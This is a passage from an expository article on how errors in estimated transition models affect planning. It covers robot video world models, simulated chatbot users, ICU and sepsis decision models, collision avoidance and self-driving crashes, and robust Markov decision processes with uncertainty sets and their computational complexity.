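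The experiment does not show that the policy increasingly exploited the plain model during training. In a related test on a simulated robot arm, Liu and colleagues took the actions a policy had tried in generated video and replayed them in the simulator. They scored how well the rewards matched the replayed outcomes, giving successes and failures equal weight. For the plain model, the score rose from 63% at the start of training to 80% after 50 rounds, whereas growing exploitation would have lowered it.

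In *World Models*, by contrast, an agent ended up performing slightly worse than random. The training data may partly explain the difference. The robot's video models learned from attempts, including failures, by the same policy that later trained in them, so they better covered what that policy was likely to do.

*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) reports a larger effect. The researchers trained policies in an original and a repaired video model and tested each policy 50 times in each of four real scenes. They ran the two policies in random order on the same object placements, and the robot's operator did not know which was running. Success rose from 46.0% with the original model to 76.5% with the repaired one. The gain was largest in a two-step task (14% to 62%) and smallest in placing a pot on a stove (70% to 86%).

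Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *WoVR* reports results for an earlier method that trains policies in a video model without special precautions. On a set of long tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, the earlier method left success unchanged at 13.8%. Model errors may have accumulated over these long tasks, but training directly in the benchmark's simulator with the same budget of 2,500 attempts also barely helped, reaching 14.6%. The new method reached 35.8%, so improvement was possible. However, it changed the video model, the points from which practice began and the schedule for updating the model together, so the result does not show how much each change contributed.

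### Predicted success that does not happen

Developers also use video models to estimate how often a finished policy will succeed. An error in the model can then lead people to deploy a policy that does not work, although it does not directly cause bad behaviour.

Liu and colleagues tested this by running a fixed policy with a bowl placed at 25 positions outside the range covered by the training data. The policy never succeeded in the LIBERO simulator, which stood in for the real system, but the plain video model predicted success 36% of the time and the corrected model 4%. With the bowl inside the usual range, the policy succeeded 68% of the time and the plain model predicted 60%, so the serious error appeared only where data were missing.

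Overestimates of success rates tend to be largest for weak policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted success rates with those measured in a simulator for four policies on three two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. Existing video models often showed the task being completed after a failed grasp. Their predictions differed from the simulator's success rates by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.1 for a corrected model. If a model overrates only the weak policies, they appear closer to the strong ones, and a developer is more likely to choose the wrong policy.

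World models for robots can predict success for actions that fail, apparently because robot data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They ran the altered actions to see which ones failed, then had the models predict the outcomes. On a physical arm moving a cup, a model further trained only on successes generated an ending closer to success than to failure for 27 of 30 failed attempts. The factory that has only run its machine slowly has a similar gap in its data, with no record of what happens at the fast setting.

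A model's predictions can also be too pessimistic. One model that Xu and colleagues tested, Cosmos Policy, controls a robot and predicts how well its actions will turn out. On one set of LIBERO tasks, it rated 79% of failed attempts as likely successes and 31% of successful attempts as likely failures. Its ratings were no better than chance at telling the two apart. On another set, it rated only 3% of failures as likely successes, but it also rated almost every successful attempt as a failure. The model had not learned how the outcome depends on the action.

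Yet this model completed about 98% of its tasks. Retraining it on failures made its predictions more accurate but did not make the robot more successful. Errors about actions the policy never takes do no harm until someone uses the estimate to choose between actions.

Some video models predict well enough to compare policies. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates across a varied set of policies. Each real rate came from 20 trials, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. This noise would keep even a perfect model's correlation below 1. The correlation could also be high if every prediction were too high by the same amount, an error that would not change the ranking of policies.

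A robot can fail even when it correctly predicts the outcome of its actions. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a policy that generates a video of the expected outcome along with its actions. The researchers reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures in familiar scenes. In 19 of them, the video correctly showed the failure, such as a block that the gripper never released, so the policy had estimated the transition correctly but chosen the wrong action. In scenes with unfamiliar changes, 13 of 20 failures came from the policy misperceiving the scene. In some of these, it grasped the wrong object and the video showed it doing so.

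*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) divides a video model into an encoder that compresses the camera image, a dynamics part that predicts the next compressed state, and a decoder that turns the predicted state back into an image. Only the dynamics part strictly corresponds to P̂. If the encoder encodes the image incorrectly, the error carries over into the dynamics part, and the resulting video may look just like one caused by bad dynamics.

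### Simulated users and tools

For a chatbot, the next state of a conversation depends mostly on what the user writes. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the user as the transition function and a simulated user as an estimate of it. This fits an MDP only loosely, because the assistant can't see what the user really wants.

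One study trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. The other was the same model after further training on real people's messages to chatbots. Other language models judged every conversation by the same criteria. In addition, 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants at a time and chose the better response at each turn.

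| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the simulator trained on real messages | Share of people's choices won against the initial assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the simulator based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. In direct comparisons, people preferred an assistant trained on more realistic users 57.3% of the time, although the two were almost equal when evaluated with the role-playing simulator. The same language-model judges supplied the reward for both, which suggests that the reward alone doesn't explain the poor result, even though the judges' ratings may differ from people's preferences.

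Suh and colleagues explain that the role-playing model writes cooperative, predictable messages, while real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. In a separate test on recorded conversations, the choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference for mathematics and coding, where an answer is usually right or wrong whatever the user says next. A larger role-playing model did not produce a better assistant.

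The same problem affects tests of finished agents. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran one customer-service agent on 165 airline and retail tasks, first with 451 people playing the customers and then with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose language models playing customers than it did with people. Simulated customers rarely complained, and they volunteered order numbers and other details at once. GPT-4o also sent fewer short messages than people did (1% of its messages, compared with 29% of theirs).

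No agent learned anything in this study, so it shows a wrong value estimate but doesn't show that an agent chose a wrong action as a result. The participants playing customers were following written instructions, and real customers may behave differently. The reward was also flawed. It depended on whether the final database matched an expected result, but the participants considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations scored as failures. The same check was used for human and simulated customers, though, so its flaws can't easily explain the difference between 63.6% and 77.8%.

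Agents that use software tools face a similar gap, and the transition estimate is only one possible source. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences between test and reality into observations, actions, transitions and rewards. In one example, an agent receives requests in several languages and understands what the user wants, but calls a tool in a form the tool can't accept. The paper classifies this as an observation problem, and a better prediction of what the tool does would not fix it.

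A simulator can also replace slow computation. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained agents that write and run machine-learning experiments. Running every experiment takes too long, so a language model predicts the score that each one would get. They split the prediction error into random noise and a systematic bias of at most B, and proved that the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible score is at most

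(a term that shrinks with training) + (a constant × B²) + (a term for noise)

More training does not reduce the bias term, but the term is an upper limit, so it allows for a permanent loss without proving that one occurs. The prediction also goes straight from an experiment to its score, so errors about what the experiment would do cannot be separated from errors about how good the result is.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that agents trained in a simulated environment matched or outperformed agents trained in the real one. The simulator's designers could hide information from the agent or adjust the difficulty at each turn. A simulator that differs from reality can therefore be useful if its designers choose the differences to help the agent learn.

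### Hospitals

*Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) solves an MDP with estimated transition probabilities to study when hospitals should move patients to intensive care. Patients on a general ward who suddenly deteriorate and need intensive care often do badly, so moving the sickest ones early may help, but intensive-care beds are scarce. The paper estimates the probabilities from records of about 175,000 stays in 21 hospitals in Northern California. It divides patients into ten levels of severity, updated every six hours, and counts how often they moved from each level to every other level, left the hospital, died or needed emergency transfer. The best policy in the model transfers everyone above a certain severity.

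To find out how much harm estimation errors could do, they searched for the most harmful transition probabilities close to their estimate and simulated a whole hospital with them. Changes of about 0.0001 in the probabilities were enough to raise deaths by 18% to 23%, depending on the policy. When they allowed a larger set of plausible errors, deaths rose by 40% to 50%.

These small changes can have large effects because bad events are rare in any six-hour period and most patients pass through many such periods. For example, the estimated probability of jumping from severity 3 to severity 9 was 0.0007, so an error of 0.0001 changes it by about a seventh.

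Random errors had a much smaller effect. When Grand-Clément and colleagues drew 20 sets of probabilities at random from the 95% confidence intervals, mortality differed from the original estimate by 3.8% on average and by 8.8% at most. Sampling errors usually point in different directions and so partly cancel, but a change that makes all patients sicker at once, such as a new infection, would shift many probabilities the same way. The researchers consider their most extreme case unlikely, because it makes death more probable and recovery less probable at every severity level.

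The errors could also change which policy looks best. Suppose a hospital wants to keep its intensive-care unit at most 72% full on average. Under the estimated probabilities, it can transfer patients of severity 5 and above, who make up 27% of patients. Under the harmful probabilities, that policy would fill 74% of the beds, so the hospital could transfer only those of severity 6 and above, who make up 10%.

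All these results come from simulation, and no patient received worse care because of the estimate. The search for harmful probabilities covers only what happens to a patient on the ward from one six-hour period to the next. It does not cover the probability of death, which the MDP fixes at 0.0009 after an early transfer and 0.476 after a crisis on the ward, both averages from the records. Confounding may affect these numbers, because the patients in the two groups probably differed in more than the timing of their transfer.

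The dispute over sepsis treatment centres on confounding. Komorowski and colleagues, whose 2018 study is the basis for ICU-Sepsis, computed a treatment policy by solving an MDP built from hospital records. They reported that in a second set of records, death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses the policy recommended.

Confounding could produce the same pattern. A doctor who gives more than the policy recommends may have seen unrecorded signs that the patient was in danger, and that danger, rather than the dose, may have caused the death. Gottesman and colleagues raised this objection in 2018 in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They also noted that very few patients receive treatment that agrees with a learned policy at every step, so an estimate of the policy's value can depend on a few patients. In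 2019, Jeter and colleagues examined the policy's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether they made medical sense.

The records aren't enough to determine how much of the policy's apparent advantage is real. Sampling error probably contributes to it, as it seems to in ICU-Sepsis when the model allows rarer treatments. Confounding and the merging of different patients into one state may also contribute. The reward is a less likely cause because it depended on whether the patient survived, which is close to what doctors want.

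### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers computed the advice by solving an MDP in which the aircraft accelerate partly at random, so the advice is the best available if aircraft move as the model assumes.

In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues checked an early version of the system against a different model of flight, in which aircraft follow fixed equations of motion and pilots obey the advice within stated limits. They proved which advice was safe under these assumptions and found situations where the system's advice conflicted with the proof. These conflicts arose in calculations on a system still under development, and it is not established that a wrong transition estimate caused them. The designers had also penalised unnecessary alerts, so some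 conflicts could reflect that trade-off in the reward.

A 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, illustrates how much such systems depend on assumptions about pilots. The older collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend, and they followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. This is only an analogy to an MDP, because TCAS used rules that engineers had written by hand. Its advice would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it, so the crews' response can be seen as a transition that differed from the one the system required. The more direct causes lay in air traffic control and in unclear instructions about whom pilots should obey.

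### Road vehicles

A self-driving car typically has software that locates surrounding objects, predicts their movements and plans the car's path. The predictions play a role similar to P̂. The companies' explanations of the crashes below do not describe an MDP, so the comparison is an analogy.

In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco at about 10 miles per hour. Nobody was hurt, and Cruise recalled the software in 300 cars. The bus was articulated, with front and rear sections joined by a flexible part. According to Cruise, the car had detected both sections before the rear one blocked its view of the front. The software kept predicting that the rear section would follow the path it expected the front to take, and relied on that prediction even as the rear section visibly slowed down, so the car braked too late. By this account, the sensors located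 the rear of the bus correctly, but the software mispredicted its motion.

Waymo reported a similar fault after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix in December 2023, a few minutes apart. Most vehicles travel in the direction they face, but a tow truck was pulling this one backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out across two lanes. In its recall notice, which covered 444 vehicles, Waymo said the software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because its orientation did not match the tow truck's. Both cars ran the same software and made the same mistake, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

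These are the two road cases that look most like the result of a wrong transition estimate. The evidence for that cause is the manufacturers' own account, which does not include a test that repeats either encounter with only the prediction corrected.

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software predicted her motion incorrectly, but largely because its perception system kept failing to identify her. The person in the driver's seat, whose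 job was to intervene, was not watching the road.

The most widely discussed case is the accident that led Cruise to stop operating driverless cars in October 2023. A car with a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) cites this accident as an example of a deployed system acting on incorrect dynamics, because the car failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it.

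Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had lost track of where the woman was. The car was programmed to pull over after a minor collision. In MDP terms, these findings suggest that the main error was about which state the car was in. Its transition estimate for pulling over with a clear road and nobody underneath may have been accurate.

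The test for telling a wrong model from a wrong goal also works here. If the planner had used the true transition function but still classified the collision as a side impact, it would still have predicted a safe stop at the kerb and pulled over. Even a crude model of motion would have been enough to keep the car still if the planner's input had included a person under the car, provided that the planner put avoiding injury ahead of clearing the road.

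The investigators identified an error of perception, and the car moved because of a fixed rule about what to do after a collision. The description in *RENEW* still has some basis. When a car's sensors lose sight of a person, it has to infer where they have gone, using a model of how people move after an impact. A better model might have helped the car keep track of her.

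## How does a robust Markov decision process guard against estimation error?

The plug-in policy ignores transition functions that fit the data almost as well as the estimate P̂ does. A *robust* Markov decision process takes them into account by replacing P̂ with an *uncertainty set*, the collection of transition functions that are plausible given the data. The planner scores each policy by its lowest value over the set and picks the policy with the highest score:

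max over policies π of [ min over transition functions Q in the set of V(π, Q) ]

The result is the *robust policy*. Researchers often describe the calculation as a game against an opponent called nature, who sees the policy and then chooses the transition function in the set that gives it the lowest expected return. Nature is only a way to picture this minimum, and the method does not assume the world is hostile.

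After twenty fast trials without a failure, the plug-in planner runs the machine fast. But a machine that breaks with probability 0.139 has a 5% chance of surviving twenty fast trials, because 0.861²⁰ is about 0.05. The 95% upper limit on p is therefore 0.139, and the uncertainty set contains every p from 0 to 0.139. When p is 0.139, fast running is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.139) = 5.5. Slow running is worth 16 whatever p is, so the robust policy runs the machine slowly. It switches to fast running only when the upper limit falls below the threshold of 1/76, which takes 227 trials with no failures or 359 trials with one failure.

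Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973, but the methods in use today come mainly from two groups that worked independently in the early 2000s. In *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), Iyengar identified the condition under which the usual theory of MDPs still holds for the robust problem. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed how to build uncertainty sets from data and still solve the problem quickly. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the theory to a broader class of sets and proved that the general problem is intractable.

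### Building the set from data

The simplest uncertainty set has one interval for each transition probability. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) describe the standard construction in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*. Each trial of an action either leads to a given next state or does not, so the number of times it does behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin flips. The interval for that transition is a *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which contains the probabilities that this count does not rule out at the chosen confidence level. An untried action gets the interval from 0 to 1 for every next state.

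Each interval has its own chance of missing the true probability. To keep the chance that any of them misses below α, the planner divides α among the intervals. With ten fast settings and α = 0.05, each setting gets 0.005, which raises the number of failure-free trials the planner needs before using a setting from 227 to 401. A model the size of ICU-Sepsis has 716 × 25 × 716, or about 12.8 million, transition probabilities. If each gets an equal share of α, a next state that never occurred in 21 trials could still have a probability of up to 0.60.

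An alternative is an *L1 ball*, which contains every distribution within a given L1 distance of the estimate. It needs one radius per state-action pair instead of one interval per next state. An inequality proved by Weissman and colleagues gives a radius that works for any distribution over S next states after n trials:

ε = √( (2/n) · ln((2^S − 2)/α) )

The third common choice uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

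D(p‖q) = Σ p(s′) · log( p(s′)/q(s′) )

The divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and researchers have used both orders. Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood sets contain every distribution q with D(p̂‖q) below a limit, which are the distributions that make the recorded data almost as likely as p̂ does. Iyengar instead limits D(q‖p̂). He sets the limit to a percentile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2n, so doubling the data halves the limit.

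The choice of set matters a great deal when an event has never occurred. The table compares four sets for the machine at 95% confidence, using the chi-squared limit for both divergences.

| Uncertainty set | Highest p in the set after 20 trials without failure | Worst-case value of fast running | Trials without failure before the policy switches to fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval with an exact upper limit | 0.139 | 5.5 | 227 |
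| L1 ball | 0.304 | 3.0 | 10,654 |
| Divergence D(p̂‖q) | 0.092 | 7.3 | 146 |
| Divergence D(q‖p̂) | 0 | 20 | 1 |

The last set gives no protection when p̂ assigns zero probability to a breakdown. D(q‖p̂) is then infinite for every q that allows one, so the set contains only p̂ and the robust policy is the plug-in policy. Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore require every probability in the reference distribution to be positive when they use the divergence with its arguments in this order.

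The third set's apparent efficiency depends on the chi-squared limit, which is an approximation for large samples. A machine with p just above 0.092 survives twenty trials about 15% of the time, and whenever it does, the set excludes the true p. By contrast, the L1 ball is very loose for rare events because its inequality has to hold for every distribution, including a fair coin.

The early papers criticized intervals. Nilim and El Ghaoui argued that they can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to overcautious policies. Iyengar advised against sets that limit the error in each probability separately, because he saw no statistical basis for choosing their size. Exact binomial limits provide that basis. Nilim and El Ghaoui's objection still applies, because a set built from separate intervals includes transition functions in which every estimate is wrong in the most harmful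 direction at once.

### What the guarantee covers

If the uncertainty set contains the true transition function P, then every policy's worst-case value is at most its true value, because the worst case is a minimum over a set that includes P. If the set contains P with probability at least 1 − α, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value with at least that probability. Grand-Clément presents this bound as the link between robust planning and statistical confidence.

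The bound holds for all policies at once, so it still holds for the one the planner picks as best. The plug-in value has no such guarantee, as the example with ten fast settings showed. A robust planner that divides α among those settings has at most a 5% chance of overvaluing one or more of them.

The loss compared with the best policy π* also has a simple bound. Write W(π) for the worst-case value of a policy and π_r for the robust policy. Then

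V(π*) − V(π_r) = [V(π*) − W(π*)] + [W(π*) − W(π_r)] + [W(π_r) − V(π_r)]

The second bracket can't be positive, because π_r has the highest worst-case value. The third can't be positive if the set contains P. The loss is therefore at most the first bracket, the amount by which the best policy's worst-case value falls below its true value. The plug-in policy's loss also included the amount by which the planner overestimated the value of the policy it chose.

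In the machine example with p = 0.05, the best policy is to run slowly, its value is certain, and the loss is zero. If p were 0.005, running fast would be worth 18.26, and a robust planner with twenty trials would lose 2.26 by cautiously running slowly.

This protection depends on the set containing P, and the usual formulas for the set allow only for sampling error. With 100 breakdowns in the first-year log of ten thousand fast steps, the 95% upper limit on p is about 0.012. The robust planner therefore runs the machine fast and calculates an expected value of at least 16.3, even if wear has since raised p to 0.05. The confounded log from operators who could feel the machine's heat would cause the same kind of error. A designer can widen the set to allow for wear or confounding, but must judge how far to widen it, and the data no longer supply a confidence level.

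### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

Nature chooses a distribution over next states for every state and action, and the problem is much easier to solve if it can make these choices separately. Iyengar took the name for this property, *rectangularity*, from the economists Epstein and Schneider. Similarly, each coordinate of a point in a rectangle can take any value in its range, regardless of the other coordinate.

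Suilen and colleagues illustrate the main cases with a small MDP, and the same distinctions apply to a machine with two fast settings, A and B:

- If the probability of a breakdown has its own interval for each setting, the set is *(s,a)-rectangular*. Nature chooses separately for every state-action pair.
- If B always breaks the machine twice as often as A, the two choices are linked, but only within one state. The set is *s-rectangular*.
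- If the machine also has a "worn" state in which the same unknown number determines the risk, a choice in one state restricts the choice in another. The set is *non-rectangular*.

With an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature can do its worst at each step without giving up any options later. The value of the robust policy then satisfies a robust version of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over q in the set for (s, a) of Σ q(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

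Grand-Clément explains why this works from nature's point of view. Ordinary MDPs are easy to solve because the planner can choose its action in each state independently. Rectangularity lets nature choose its distributions independently in each state too. Once the policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the distributions in the set and its goal is to minimize the planner's reward.

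*Robust value iteration* solves the equation by repetition:

1. Start with any guess for the value of each state, such as 0.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in the set that gives the lowest expected reward plus discounted future value. This step is the *inner minimisation*.
3. Set each state's new value to the highest of these worst cases over the actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values hardly change, then choose the action with the best worst case in each state.

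The worst case for fast running is always p = 0.139, since a breakdown is the worst outcome. In the first round all future values are 0, so fast running scores 1 and slow running 0.8. In the second round they score 1.82 and 1.75. In the third round slow running moves ahead, with 2.53 against 2.49, because the future value at risk in a breakdown now outweighs the extra immediate reward from running fast. Slow running stays ahead from then on, and its value climbs towards 16. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, because taking a minimum or maximum cannot enlarge the largest difference between two sets of values. After 144 rounds the value is within 0.01 of its limit.

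With more than two next states, the inner minimisation takes some work. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast method for sets in which each probability may differ from its estimate by at most δ. It sorts the next states by value, then moves as much probability as the limits allow from the best to the worst, then from the second best to the second worst, and so on.

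Suppose four next states are worth 20, 15, 5 and 0, with estimated probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.05, and δ is 0.1. Nature first moves 0.1 of probability from the state worth 20 to the state worth 0. Those two probabilities have then reached their limits, so it moves 0.1 from the state worth 15 to the state worth 5. The expected value falls from 13.75 to 10.75.

For Iyengar's divergence sets, a standard result in optimisation reduces the search over whole distributions to a search for one number λ. With v(s′) for the reward plus discounted value of reaching s′ and t for the limit on the divergence, the lowest expected value is

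max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λ · log Σ p̂(s′) · exp(−v(s′)/λ) − λt ]

A computer can find λ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

Nilim and El Ghaoui's conclusion that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost" refers to how computing time grows in theory, and the difference can be larger in practice. Iyengar timed robust and ordinary value iteration on random MDPs with ten actions, using a set similar to his divergence sets. Both needed about 150 rounds. The robust version took a little under twice as long with 500 states, but with 2,000 states it took 650 seconds compared with 136. He called these results preliminary and had not optimised the code.

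### When the best policy tosses a coin

With an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set, the planner never needs to randomise. The worst-case transition probabilities for each action can be set independently of those for other actions, so randomising gives a weighted average of the actions' worst-case values, which can't exceed the highest of them.

This argument fails when the risks of different actions in one state are linked. Suppose an engineer knows that the breakdown probabilities of settings A and B add up to 0.02, but doesn't know each one. If the planner always uses one setting, that setting carries the whole 0.02 in the worst case, and fast running is worth 14.49. If the planner instead chooses between A and B by a fair coin toss at each step, the breakdown probability averages 0.01 however the 0.02 is split. Fast running is then worth 16.81, more than the 16 from running slowly. A planner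 with an (s,a)-rectangular set would have to allow for a risk of 0.02 at both settings, and so would run the machine slowly.

The coin helps only if nature must choose before the coin lands. Suilen and colleagues point out that papers often leave this assumption unstated. If nature could see the chosen setting first, it would assign that setting the full 0.02 every time, and slow running would again be the best choice. The assumption is reasonable for a real machine, because a coin toss does not change the physical properties of the settings.

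Wiesemann and colleagues proved that randomised policies without memory are sufficient for s-rectangular sets that are *convex*, meaning that they contain every mixture of their members. Such policies can still be awkward to use. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states in which the best policy takes one action with an irrational probability, √3 − 1, or about 0.73. He also notes that randomisation can be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance in health care.

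### An adversary that chooses once or at every step

A *static* adversary chooses one transition function before the process starts, which matches the usual assumption that P is fixed. A *time-varying* adversary can choose a different distribution from the set each time the process returns to the same state.

Nilim and El Ghaoui note that with a static adversary, past data are good evidence about the future, so it is easy to build a set with a known confidence level, but the resulting game seems hard to solve in general. The time-varying game is easy to solve with the recursion above. They therefore build the set as if P were fixed and solve the problem as if it could vary. This is safe because a time-varying adversary can do everything a static one can, so the planner may underestimate its worst-case value but won't overestimate it.

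The two adversaries are often equally harmful. Iyengar proved that a policy that always acts the same way in the same state has the same worst-case value against both. Under such a policy, an adversary faces the same problem on every visit to a state, so it gains nothing by changing the transition probabilities between visits.

The difference can matter when the planner remembers what has happened. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a planner repeatedly presses one of two buttons. One leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the start. The planner doesn't know which button is which. Without memory, it can do no better than press at random, for an expected discounted return of 4.87 at γ = 0.95. With memory, it can press at random once, see the result, and press the right button from then on, which raises the return to 9.27. This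 works against a static adversary, but not against one that can swap the buttons after every press.

In the button example, the set has only two members. If it also contained every mixture of them, a static adversary could make each button give a reward half the time, and the planner would learn nothing from the first press. For convex rectangular sets, memory therefore does not improve the worst case. A planner that learns may still collect more reward whenever P is better than the worst case, but the max-min criterion does not count that gain.

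Which adversary is realistic depends on how quickly the system changes. Iyengar contrasts road traffic, where conditions may change before a driver returns to the same junction, with data networks, where messages pass through the same points too quickly for the probabilities to change. The time-varying version has an advantage for a machine that wears out, because its guarantee holds while p drifts, as long as p stays within the set.

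### When errors in different states are linked

Rectangular sets can be far too pessimistic when one unknown quantity affects many states. Iyengar gives the example of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Both steps depend on the same number of blue balls, but with a rectangular set the worst case can combine one number for the first step with a different number for the second.

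Dropping rectangularity makes the problem much harder. For general sets, even calculating the worst-case value of a single policy is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method. Grand-Clément proves this using the problem of finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once.

In the proof, the states are towns and nature chooses the probability of taking each road. The planner has no choices to make and earns 1 whenever the process is in its home town, so nature lowers the total reward by delaying each return. The uncertainty set links the states by also requiring the probabilities of the roads into each town to add up to 1. With N towns, this constraint keeps the average time between visits home to at most N steps, so the total reward is at least 1/(1 − γ^N). Nature can achieve this minimum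 only if the map has a round trip through every town. Calculating the worst-case value would therefore show whether such a trip exists.

Linked errors can also make the best policy depend on where the process starts. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the worst-case value of an unknown probability is high for one state and low for another. The best policy prepares for one extreme when the starting state is known, but hedges between the two when the process may start in either state.

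Some linked sets are still manageable. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write every transition distribution as a mixture of a few unknown distributions called *factors*:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ u_i(s, a) · w_i(s′), summed over factors i

The weights u_i are known and the factors w_i are uncertain. In a hospital model, for example, one factor might describe how patients with an infection deteriorate, and its weight could depend on how ill they are. A more dangerous infection would then change the prospects of many groups of patients together. Separate intervals can't represent this link between groups.

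Any uncertainty set can be written in this form with enough factors, so this alone does not make the problem easier. Goyal and Grand-Clement also assume that nature chooses each factor independently of the others. Nature's problem then becomes an ordinary MDP again, and a form of robust value iteration finds the best policy, which can be deterministic. In their two numerical examples, this policy did better than the one from an s-rectangular set, both under the original estimate and in the worst case.

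Schnitzer and colleagues use a different kind of known structure. In one of their examples, a rover on Mars receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. A command arrives with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The weights v₁ and v₂ are known and depend on the rover's position, while the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but the same everywhere. They first estimate an interval for each transition probability, then keep only the values of θ₁ and θ₂ that put every probability inside its interval, so data from one position also narrow the estimates for the others.

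The resulting set is non-rectangular, so the method encloses it in a rectangular one, which makes the problem easier to solve. The larger set still contains P whenever the smaller one does, so the guarantee holds, but the result is somewhat more pessimistic. On benchmarks with up to 1.7 million states, the method gave much less uncertainty than separate intervals did. It can also reveal that the model is wrong. If no values of θ₁ and θ₂ satisfy all the intervals, the data contradict the assumed structure at the chosen confidence level.

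A robust planner also benefits from pooling trials, the simplest way to use shared structure. If all ten fast settings are known to share one p, the planner needs 227 trials without failure across all ten, instead of 401 on a single setting.

### How hard the rectangular problems are

Robust value iteration can approximate the exact value as closely as the user likes, but it may never reach it. For ordinary MDPs, linear programming finds the exact answer in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Iyengar noted that the obvious robust version of that linear program lacks the property that makes the original easy to solve. Two papers from 2026 settle part of what remained open.

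Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies sets defined by linear inequalities, which include intervals and L1 balls. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, he proves that a computer can find the exact worst-case value of a given policy in polynomial time. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given worst-case value is in NP, so a computer can quickly check a proposed policy. For s-rectangular sets, where the best policy may have to randomise, he shows only that a computer can decide this with a reasonable amount of memory, though it might take very long.

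Pérez also explains that a general fast method would be surprising because it would solve *parity games*, a kind of two-player game on a graph, in polynomial time. Whether that is possible is a long-standing open question. The difficulty comes from long horizons. If the discount factor is fixed in advance, *robust policy iteration*, which alternates between finding a policy's worst case and improving the policy, runs in polynomial time for (s,a)-rectangular sets.

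Asadi and colleagues prove a stronger result for sets that limit the error in each probability to δ. With a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic steps in robust policy iteration depends only on the number of states and actions, not on how many digits the probabilities have. Behzadian and colleagues had claimed a polynomial bound for such sets in 2021. Asadi and colleagues explain that the 2021 paper gave no proof and that the technique it cited does not establish the bound, partly because the technique would require listing each set's corners, and there can be exponentially many.

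### Two early tests

Iyengar tested robust planning on random problems in which a planner decides when to stop a process and collect a reward. Each process had 100 or 200 states, and he estimated its transition probabilities from a simulated run, which lasted a million steps for the smaller processes. At 95% confidence, the robust policies earned about 15% less than the plug-in policies if the estimate was exactly right, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. The worst-case comparison necessarily favoured the robust policies, because he used the same uncertainty set to compute and test them. He did not report how either kind of policy performed under the true probabilities, although he had generated them.

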